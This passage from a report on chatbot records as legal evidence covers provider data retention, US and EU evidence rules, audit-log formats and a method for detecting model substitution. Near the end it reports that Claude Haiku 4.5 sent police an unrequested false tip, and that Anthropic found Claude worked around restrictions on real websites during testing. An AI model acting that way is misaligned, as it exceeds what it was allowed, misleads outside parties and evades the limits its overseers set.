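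### How the two positions converged

Anthropic meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's approach. At the start of September it announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, many of which had found the June rule difficult to accept. It repeated that detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, and said that criminals who steal a customer's login are hard to spot without stored data. But it no longer insisted on holding the data itself or having its own staff review the flags. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR.

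The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. When the software detects a threat, it writes the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or answers. Customers who do not use the new system and have no temporary exemption remain under the 30-day rule.

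Within about three months of OpenAI's preview, the companies had reached fairly similar designs. Anthropic seems to have been right that somebody must store the text, since OpenAI's system stores it too. OpenAI also seems to have been right that this need not be the provider, and Anthropic's change of course is good evidence for that. We can't tell how many attacks either system misses from descriptions of where the data is stored.

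Neither company designed its system to settle what a chatbot told a patient. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's system detects abuse but does not give a business a forensic record, and that zero data retention moves the burden of producing evidence onto the customer. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, includes appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on this kind of infrastructure.

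With the pharmacy's chatbot, OpenAI's system would save a routine question about a dose to the pharmacy's storage only if sampling selected it. Anthropic's system might store more of the traffic, but the only copy would still belong to the pharmacy, the company the patient is likely to sue. Under Anthropic's original June rule, Anthropic or its cloud partner would also have kept a copy for 30 days, which a court could have compared with the pharmacy's. Storing the text only with the customer is better for confidentiality, but it leaves no second copy for detecting an edited log.

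### What a business can log for itself

A business can keep a lasting record of its staff's ChatGPT use, but it has to plan ahead. OpenAI offers a Compliance Platform to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, its products for large organisations and universities. One part is an append-only log, meaning the system can add new entries but not alter old ones. The other part lets the customer query the current state of the workspace. The customer can feed data from both into the software it already uses for lawsuits and security monitoring.

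OpenAI keeps the append-only log for only 30 days. A customer that wants a longer record must continuously download the entries and store them under its own policy. Technical changes can still interrupt that archive. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs and told customers that it would remove the old route on 5 June. A business that missed the notice could have a gap in its records from that date without knowing it.

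The append-only design gives some protection against an employee who edits a chat. But once the business has downloaded the entries to its own servers, its administrators can change them unless it takes further precautions. OpenAI could expose a change by comparing the business's copy with its own log, but only for the first 30 days.

Employees have less privacy under this arrangement than they might expect. Eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days, whatever retention period the workspace has set. If the woman in the medicine case had asked her question through a work account, her employer might have a complete copy of the chat, but she could not have exported it herself.

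### What users can take with them

People with personal accounts can export their data, but the contents vary by service. In 2025 a ChatGPT export included message times and model names. It stored each conversation as a tree, so answers A, B and C from the earlier example of the edited kidney question could all appear in the file. This makes the export considerably better than a screenshot for showing that a conversation is complete. Claude's export included a time for each message but generally no model version. Takeout, Google's general tool for downloading account data, exported Gemini conversations as a dated list of activity, which made it harder to tell which messages belonged to the same conversation.

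All three exports left out the provider's system prompt and deleted chats, and none of the companies signed the file. If someone changed a dose in a ChatGPT export, the timestamps and model names would make the altered answer more convincing. The provider could detect the change by checking its own log, if it still had one. An unsigned export is therefore most useful while the provider still has the conversation, although the user needs it more after the provider has deleted it.

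### Thirty days and two years

People usually have two years to sue for a personal injury in California, and three in New York and England. In England, the period can start later if the person did not know at first that they had a case. For children, the period often starts at 18, so someone injured at 14 in California might still be able to sue at 19.

The suits over deaths that families linked to chatbots came sooner than this, but still well after 30 days. The Raines and the Adams estate each sued after about four months, and Megan Garcia after about eight. The Tumbler Ridge family sued nine months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. If an ordinary 30-day retention period had started at the death or the ban, most or all of the chats in these cases would have been deleted before the plaintiffs sued.

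In the medicine case, the provider had the text for at most 37 days, from 3 March to 9 April. If the woman lives in California, she has about 730 days to sue, so the provider's copy would exist for about 5 percent of that time. Keeping deleted chats for 90 days would not have helped her, because she complained 102 days after deleting hers. Keeping them for six months would have been enough for her, but not for somebody who sued near the end of the limitation period.

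Covering the whole two years would mean keeping deleted chats about 24 times as long as the provider does now. If people kept deleting chats at the same rate, the provider would eventually hold about 24 times as many chats that users had asked it to erase, all exposed to hackers and to lawyers in unrelated cases.

A narrower option is to extend the retention period only for disputed chats. Anthropic's consumer policy already allows it to keep chats longer to resolve disputes. Under a rule like that, the provider could have preserved the woman's conversation if she had complained by 9 April. Whether she could have done so depends on when she became ill and how soon she or her doctors connected the illness with the chatbot's answer.

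## What does a court need before it accepts a chat record?

A US federal court needs little before it lets a jury see a chat record, whether the record is a screenshot, an export or a log. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party says it is. Lawyers call this authentication. Most state courts apply similar rules.

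A judge should treat a screenshot as authenticated if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, even if she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that it is. Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, and Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a live witness for some records.

| Route | What the party offers | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | Testimony from a witness with knowledge | The woman testifies that she took the screenshot on 3 March |
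| 901(b)(4) | Distinctive content and circumstances | The chat mentions her prescription, and the layout matches the app as it looked in March |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that a system produces accurate results | An engineer explains how the provider's servers write the log |
| 902(11) | A custodian's certificate for a business record | The provider certifies its log, if it still has one |
| 902(13) | A certificate that an electronic system produces accurate records | An expert certifies the phone's record of when it created the image |
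| 902(14) | A certificate that a copy matches its source | An examiner certifies a copy of the phone's files |

Her own testimony would probably be enough. The certificates matter more to companies and prosecutors, who would otherwise have to bring an engineer to every trial. A party that relies on a certificate must give the other side advance notice and a chance to inspect the record.

A certificate can also leave open who wrote the messages. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company's records custodian. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the certificate was not enough, because Facebook could confirm that messages had passed between certain accounts at certain times, but not who had written them. The court still upheld the use of the chats because other evidence tied them to the defendant. An AI company's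 certificate would likewise not establish who wrote the user's half of a conversation. It would be stronger evidence for the chatbot's half, which the company's own system wrote.

### What a hash proves under Rule 902(14)

Rule 902(14), in force since December 2017, covers data copied from a device or file and checked by "a process of digital identification". According to the drafters' note, this usually means comparing hashes. An examiner hashes the data on the woman's phone, copies the data, hashes the copy, and certifies that the two hashes match. Everyone can then work from the copy without arguing about whether the copying changed anything.

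The certificate proves nothing about what happened before the examiner arrived. Suppose the chatbot recommended two tablets, and on 19 June the woman used an image editor to change this to twelve. If the examiner copies her phone on 21 June, the hash of the copy will match the hash of the doctored picture. They would also match if she had cropped out a warning or deleted half the conversation. Under the drafters' note, the other side can still dispute who put the data on the device and whether it contains hearsay.

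For the earlier period, the court needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. From 3 March until 21 June, the screenshot's chain would consist of her own account and whatever the phone recorded, and from then on, of dated forms and matching hashes. US courts usually treat a gap in the chain as a reason for the jury to trust the evidence less, and exclude it only if the gap is serious.

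### Is a chatbot's answer hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its content is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. This rule is seldom a serious obstacle in a dispute over what a chatbot wrote, even though almost everything in a chat log was written outside the courtroom.

Suppose the chatbot told the woman that twelve tablets a day were safe. Its answer isn't hearsay if she offers it only to show that the chatbot wrote it and that she relied on it, rather than to prove that twelve tablets are safe. Her own message mentioning a kidney problem isn't hearsay either if she offers it to show what information the chatbot had. If she offers it to prove that she had the problem, it is hearsay, and she would do better to produce her medical records.

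The provider can use her messages against her for any purpose, because Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when an opponent offers them. Under the same rule, prosecutors could use Jonathan Rinderknecht's questions to ChatGPT against him. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts changes to the federal rules, reported that an amendment to Rule 801 would take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervened. The amendment would let jurors treat an earlier inconsistent statement by a witness who is not a party as proof of the facts in it. Previously, they could often use it only to doubt the witness. If the woman's husband testified that she never took the tablets, but had told a chatbot in March that she had, his chat could help prove that she took them.

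Sometimes a party wants the jury to believe what a model wrote. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, and courts have generally held that output a machine generates by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth. The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a program.

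Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts could then apply the existing exceptions to decide which outputs to admit. This might work well in the police officer's case, but it would make little difference in the woman's, because she isn't asking anybody to believe the chatbot.

A provider's log also records the time of each message and the model version. If the woman offers these entries against the provider, she can argue that they are machine output or that they are the provider's own statements, and either argument should work. A provider offering the log in its own defence can also argue that the entries are machine output, or it can use Rule 803(6), the exception for records that a business makes at the time of the events as a regular practice. But that exception doesn't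 make a user's messages true merely because a company stored them.

### The rest of the conversation

Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can insist that the jury also see any other part that it should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023, this has applied even to parts that would otherwise be hearsay. The rule is meant to solve problems like the one OpenAI raised in the Raine case, that the family's excerpts lacked context.

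A lawyer might also argue that Rule 106 doesn't apply to a model's output because the output is not a "statement". Even then, a judge would probably reach the same result as under the rule by using her general power to control how the parties present evidence.

A more serious problem is that Rule 106 only helps with text that still exists. In the medicine case, the provider may suspect that a warning followed the answer in the screenshot, but it has erased the chat, so it can't produce the text. It could only ask the woman, under oath, what came next.

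### Getting in and being believed

Admitting the screenshot lets jurors see it, but they still decide how much weight to give it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article on this division of labour, in which judges screen disputed exhibits and jurors decide whether the admitted ones are genuine. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier point out that this arrangement assumes people can tell real media from synthetic media reasonably well.

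That assumption is especially weak for chats. A juror might notice something wrong with the lips in a fake video, but a fake chat differs from a real one only in its words. Jurors would have to judge it by the surrounding evidence, such as the phone's records, what the woman told her doctors, and whether she seems honest.

The provider would need some reason to suspect this particular woman, and couldn't simply tell jurors that screenshots are easy to fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a defence demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

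A screenshot can also persuade a tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger gave a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia a screenshot of the airline's chatbot wrongly telling him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he won. The dispute was over whether the airline was responsible for the chatbot's words, not whether the screenshot was forged. The tribunal also had looser evidence rules than a US federal court, and much less money was at stake than in an injury claim.

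### The proposed deepfake rule

The Advisory Committee has spent about three years on two possible rules for AI evidence. Only one of them, Rule 901(c), has much to do with proving that a chat happened. It would apply when a party claims that the other side's evidence was fabricated with generative AI, and it has two steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a fabrication. A bare accusation is not enough.
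2. If the challenger manages this, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step is a big change from current law. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, its reporter, Daniel Capra of Fordham University, explained that a witness who recognises the people in a video can currently get it before the jury, even against a credible claim that it is fake. Under the draft note, such testimony would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. Once the challenger had completed the first step, the judge who gives a screenshot a 30 percent chance of being genuine would have to exclude it.

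So the woman's testimony might no longer be enough to get her screenshot admitted. Much would depend on how easily the provider could complete the first step. The Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could do so if fakes are undetectable. Capra admitted the difficulty but thought signs such as the item's origin on a particular device could be enough. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, worried instead that a defendant might shift the burden fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in a video.

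Capra has since proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts eight, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody, the absence of the original file, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item. Several of these would fit an honest chatbot user. The woman's case is about her use of generative AI. She has a picture of the chat but not the chat itself, and if she sent the picture through an app that strips metadata, her lawyer's copy will lack that too. A judge in a chat case would have to discount some of these facts to avoid penalising people for having used a chatbot.

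The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply to somebody who changed the dose in a browser's developer tools. That is easier than using AI and just as hard to spot. At the May meeting, some committee members asked whether the rule should cover every kind of forgery. Capra had reservations because a broader rule would unsettle established law on matters such as social media evidence.

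### The proposed rule for AI output

The other draft, Rule 707, is about whether AI output is reliable. It would apply when a party calls no expert but offers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would then have to show that the output meets the standards that courts apply to expert witnesses.

In the medicine case, the chatbot's answer is the event in dispute. Nobody is offering it to the jury as an expert opinion, so Rule 707 should not apply. It would apply if the woman's lawyer asked an AI model whether the screenshot was genuine and offered the model's answer as evidence. Under the draft note, the judge would then consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. This could give companies that sell AI analysis for use in court a reason to keep better logs, but it would not give companies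 that run ordinary chatbots the same reason.

### Where the two drafts stand

Neither draft was in force in early December 2026. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment, and it was published in August. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a revised version but chose not to publish it for a second round of comment. The revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

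The committee has never published Rule 901(c). UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee held the draft back so that it could act quickly if problems arose. The committee held it back again on 7 May 2026, partly because of a survey in which only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded (about 1.6 percent) had encountered a deepfake challenge. The federal defenders' representative wanted to publish the draft anyway, while the Justice Department thought the existing rules were adequate.

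The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the public learned of the fabrication only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. It is still unclear whether the informant used AI.

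The committee took both drafts to a meeting with outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson told it that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the corporate defence group LCJ, had suggested asking whether lawyers can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*.

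For chat records, the delay probably does little harm. Forged text is a real risk, but the public disputes so far have mostly been about access, context and causation, which neither draft would do much to address.

### When the record is gone

Rule 1002 normally requires the original of a writing to prove what it contained, but Rule 1004 excuses a party who no longer has it, unless she lost or destroyed it in bad faith. Ordinary deletion of a chat about her health isn't bad faith. The woman could therefore use her screenshot or testify about what she remembers reading.

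Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the provider's loss of the log. A party must preserve relevant electronic information once it is sued or can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The rule applies if the party then loses the information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing else can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing record. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, not if it was merely careless.

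Routine deletion is therefore excusable until a company has reason to expect a dispute. In the medicine case, the provider erased the chat on 9 April and first heard of the complaint on 20 June, so it would almost certainly face no penalty. If the woman had complained on 1 April, the provider would have had eight days to stop the deletion, and letting it go ahead could have been a failure to take reasonable steps. Even then, she would need to show intent before the jury could presume that the chat supported her.

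This gives a provider little reason to keep chats longer in general, but good reason to be able to stop a deletion quickly. If a judge has already ordered preservation, as in the New York Times case, the court can also punish disobedience under a different part of Rule 37.

Once the woman plans to sue, she must also keep her phone and the original image. If she was already planning to sue when she deleted the chat on 10 March, the provider could use Rule 37(e) against her.

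### What European law presumes

eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, also makes it easy to offer electronic evidence. A court cannot reject a signature or timestamp solely because it is electronic or because it doesn't meet the regulation's highest standard, "qualified". But qualified signatures and timestamps have legal effects that the US federal rules do not provide. A qualified service comes from a company that a national authority supervises and lists publicly.

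Under eIDAS, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can make this kind of signature, so an AI company would use the equivalent for organisations, an electronic seal. If the seal is qualified, the court presumes that the data is intact and came from the stated organisation. If the data has a qualified timestamp, the court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since.

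The other side can still rebut a presumption, for example by proving that someone had stolen the company's key. Unless it does, the user can rely on the seal. A US certificate under Rule 902(13) satisfies the authentication requirement, but jurors can still disbelieve the record.

None of these presumptions establishes that the content is true or complete. A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries courts presume to be intact and in the right order. Such a ledger would help against someone reordering messages afterwards, but not against a system failing to record a message in the first place.

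The EU is also stricter about withheld evidence. Under its new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. The claimant does not have to prove intent. But the company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so the duty would not cover a chat it had already erased.

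### The medicine case with only a screenshot

If the woman testifies in a US federal court that she took the screenshot on 3 March and that it shows what the chatbot wrote, the judge would very likely admit it. The provider has no log to contradict her, and arguing that screenshots can be faked probably wouldn't help it much without specific evidence that this one was forged.

It can still ask why she deleted the chat and what appeared below the edge of the screen. Her best supporting evidence would be phone records dating the image to 3 March, and hospital notes recording that she blamed a chatbot before she spoke to a lawyer. An honest witness with both would have a decent chance of persuading a jury about the chat's wording, but without either, the case would depend almost entirely on whether the jurors believed her.

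A European court would also weigh the screenshot with her testimony under its national rules, and eIDAS would give her no presumption. If she had obtained a qualified timestamp for the image on 3 March, the court would presume that it existed in that form on that day, but she would still have to prove that the chatbot wrote the words.

### The medicine case with a signed receipt

If the provider had given her a signed receipt on 3 March covering her question, the answer and the time, she would have stronger evidence. In the US, an expert could check the signature and certify the result under Rule 902(13), or explain it in court. The expert would also need evidence that the public key belonged to the provider on that date. The provider could still object, but it would have to explain how its key signed words that its chatbot never wrote. Most providers would probably concede the wording, as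 OpenAI did with the Raines' excerpts.

If she instead sues a pharmacy that runs its chatbot on the provider's model, she could not use the provider's signature as an admission by the pharmacy, because the signature is not the pharmacy's statement. She would have to argue that the receipt is machine output, or find another exception to the hearsay rule for the time recorded in it.

In the EU, the receipt's value would depend heavily on how the provider had signed it. An ordinary digital signature would be admissible and probably very persuasive, but the user might need an expert to explain it. With a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp, the court would presume that the origin, wording and time were correct unless the provider disproved them, even though the two receipts could be almost identical cryptographically. Providers may be slow to offer the qualified version because they would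 pay for it and the user would get most of the benefit.

Under either system, the provider could accept that the receipt is accurate and still argue that its chatbot corrected the dose in the next message, because the receipt covers only one exchange.

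## What do investigators need beyond the transcript?

An authentic transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, but often not why. Suppose the woman in the medicine case proves that the chatbot told her to take twelve tablets a day. The model might have made a mistake. If a pharmacy ran the chatbot, its staff might have typed the wrong limit into the system prompt. The chatbot might have looked up a web page about a weaker tablet, or relied on information from a January chat that she took a low-strength version. The transcript could be identical in all four cases, but the party to blame and the fix would differ.

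### The data around a conversation

| Data | What it could show in the medicine case | Does it identify her? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the answer came from a version with known dosing errors | No, unless the provider built it for one customer |
| System prompt | Whether the provider or pharmacy supplied a wrong limit or told the model to omit warnings | Usually not |
| Memory and custom instructions | What the model carried over from her earlier chats and settings | Yes, often in detail |
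| Retrieved documents | Whether a web page or file contained the wrong number | Public pages rarely do, but her own files would |
| Tool calls | What the model searched for, sent or changed, and what came back | Often, and they can name other people too |
| Safety-filter decisions | Whether a filter checked the answer and let it through | Only if linked to her account, where they also label her |
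| Sampling settings | How much randomness the model used in choosing words | No |

Model versions, system prompts and sampling settings usually apply to thousands or millions of people at once. A provider could keep a dated history of them for years with almost no risk to users' privacy, although it might want to hide its system prompts from competitors. Memory and tool calls are much harder to store safely, and they are also the most likely explanation when only one person gets an odd answer.

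A dated history won't always identify the right configuration. Companies often release a change to some of their users first, so two people who ask the same question in the same minute can be using different configurations. The record of each conversation therefore needs a short identifier for the configuration that produced it.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a similar problem in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. An imaginary bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later call unsuitable. The bank's investigators need to know which model version, prompt templates and sampling settings were live at the time, who approved them, and whether anybody had rushed out an emergency fix. They argue that at many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email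 threads.

Ojewale and colleagues propose one shared log, in which each entry's hash covers the entry before it. They wrote a small open-source version. For live traffic, it records hashes of the requests and answers instead of the full text, with an optional short preview. This is good for privacy, but an investigator could then only check a transcript that somebody else had kept. They also accept that a log of events doesn't establish causes. It could show that the bank changed a prompt on Monday and that the bad advice followed on Tuesday, but someone would still have to work out whether the two were connected.

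Rerunning the question can help with that, if the provider still has the old model. Suppose investigators restore the version, system prompt and settings from 3 March and ask the woman's question 1,000 times. If the model produces the twelve-tablet answer 600 times, the configuration has a serious fault. If that answer never appears, they should suspect the screenshot somewhat more, or look for missing context such as her saved memories. But they couldn't rule out that the model gave the answer, because an error with a one in a thousand chance of occurring on each attempt would not appear in 1,000 attempts about 37 percent of the time.

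### A common format for the record

Each company stores these data in its own way, which makes records hard to compare. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The format is mainly for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answering questions.

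Every record has an identifier and a session, and the session must name the model and its provider. Inside is an ordered list of entries of five types:

- messages from the user or the model
- tool calls, with the tool's name and the data sent to it
- tool results
- reasoning, where the model exposes it
- system events, such as a change of permissions

Each message can point to the one before it, so the format can represent all three branches of the edited kidney question. It has no standard field for memory, sampling settings or safety-filter decisions, though a company may add its own fields. Timestamps on individual messages are optional. A company could follow the format exactly and still leave out much of what an investigator needs.

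Investigators also need to treat reasoning entries with caution because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the process that produced its actions. If the chatbot had written "the maximum for this strength is twelve" before answering, investigators would have a useful lead, but they would still need to check whether any document or prompt contained that number.

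The company can seal the record in a signed envelope. The signature covers the record and a protected header, but not a second header containing a summary with the provider's name and the start time. Somebody could change the date in that summary without invalidating the signature, so a careful reader would take the date from the record.

Slides for the IETF's 125th meeting advertise cryptographic proof that the recorded behaviour is the actual behaviour. A signature alone can't provide this, because a dishonest company could sign a false record. Birkholz and colleagues plan to combine signatures with other IETF methods, which would supply evidence about the recording software and put signed records in a log that outsiders can inspect.

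They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, a figure they reached by comparing existing rules, such as a six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act and 12 months in the payment card industry's security standard. Twelve months would have preserved the woman's chat well past her complaint, but it covers only half of the two years she has to sue in California. They also note that companies must balance retention against data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary.

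The format is still a proposal. The February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026, because such drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews or replaces them. Other engineers have since used the format in a later IETF draft, which places these records inside a broader format for conversations. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting describe removing a single entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest. Removing entries this way would be useful for tool calls, which often include details of people who never used the chatbot.

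### Was it the named model?

The provider's own software writes the model's name in such a record, so a provider that had switched to a cheaper model could still sign a record naming the expensive one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this switch without making the provider reveal its model.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, it calculates a score for every token it knows. Two models may choose the same word but will rarely give all the candidates the same scores. The method uses these scores as follows:

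1. The provider publishes a hash of its model, which commits it to that exact model.
2. As the model answers a question, the provider records the scores behind each choice and sends the user a salted commitment to them along with the answer.
3. If somebody requests an audit, the provider reruns the exchange through the committed model, forcing it to make the same choices, and measures how far the new scores are from the recorded ones.
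4. The provider hands over the distances with a proof that it calculated them correctly.

The scores never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Guo and colleagues therefore convert each set of scores into probabilities and measure the total variation distance between them:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. When the researchers ran Meta's Llama 3 70B honestly, 0.017 percent of tokens had a distance above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7 percent when they ran the model with less precise arithmetic, and to 11 percent when they substituted a version about a ninth of the size.

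An audit flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. Across the tests, it caught 42 to 99 percent of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of those produced with arithmetic that takes less compute. Guo and colleagues estimated that the false alarm rate was below one in 100,000. They used a statistical model because they had tested only thousands of honest answers, and none had triggered an alarm.

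The method is mainly meant to catch a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its traffic. It can do this even with a low detection rate, because an auditor posing as an ordinary user can check many answers. If each dishonest answer has a 1 percent chance of detection, checking about 3,000 answers gives a 95 percent chance of catching such a provider.

The woman has only one answer to check. An audit that flagged it would be strong evidence that the provider hadn't run the model it claimed. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that it had, and especially weak evidence against the use of lower-precision arithmetic. The published tests also replaced large models with much smaller ones, whereas a dispute might depend on whether the provider used the version from before or after a minor safety update. Those versions could be far more alike, and the tests don't show whether the method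 can distinguish them.

The proof treats the prompt as public, so a provider with a secret system prompt would need to commit to that prompt as well. The prototype also runs its check inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so anyone relying on the result has to trust that hardware.

Recording the scores slowed everyday service by 1 percent or less. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so checking a ten-second reply would take about 1 to 2.5 hours, but the provider does this only for the few answers that somebody audits.

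Storing the scores takes about 1 KB per token, or about 500 KB for a 500-token answer, compared with perhaps 2 KB for the text. Guo and colleagues suggest that the provider delete the scores if nobody requests an audit within a set time. This is also necessary for privacy, because a provider that erased a chat but kept its scores could still reproduce the model's choices, and therefore its answer. The woman would have had to request an audit within that time, and she complained 109 days after the chat.

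### Incidents that no user would report

The woman at least knows that she used a chatbot, whereas police in Philadelphia had no obvious way of knowing that a model had written a tip they received. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website there, although no member of the public had asked it to. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

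Anthropic disclosed the episode that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, while Anthropic was testing it or using it internally. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report can only cover the incidents Anthropic found, so it is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

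User-side exports wouldn't have helped the police, who had no conversation to export. They needed a record of the model's tool calls and someone at Anthropic to look through it. Two months is twice the standard retention period for API traffic. If a customer's agent had sent the tip through an ordinary API account, the provider might have deleted its copy before anyone noticed, unless its safety software had flagged the exchange.

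### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires something different. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as banks or hospitals.

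Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This restriction protects much of the evidence in the table above, which a company could otherwise destroy unintentionally by fixing the fault.

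Most of these duties have not started. The logging rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 kept its 2026 date because it is in a different chapter. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules for classifying those, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

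The four provisions normally don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers a medical question, because its provider doesn't offer it for a listed use. A pharmacy chatbot designed to set doses for individual patients might count as a medical device, and the 2028 date would then apply. If the rules had already covered the woman's chatbot, its logs would have been kept for six months, until September, and she complained in June.

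Even then, the logs might not have contained her conversation. Birkholz and colleagues claim that all the AI-specific rules they reviewed require companies to record inputs and outputs. But the part of Article 12 they cite concerns biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database. For other high-risk systems, the article requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, which may not include every prompt and answer.

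Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. It could in principle cover harm from an ordinary chatbot, but it sets no minimum period for keeping conversations.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, targets much larger disasters. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Reportable incidents also include injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Bad dosing advice to one patient would not qualify, and the false police tip almost certainly wouldn't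 either. The law also doesn't require anyone to keep chat logs.

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI. Such a clause binds companies that sell to the government, so even a strict one would do little for members of the public using commercial chatbots. Agencies don't have to preserve all their own chats either. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a chat counts as one depends on circumstances such as the agency's reliance on the output to make a decision.

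### What prosecutors will ask

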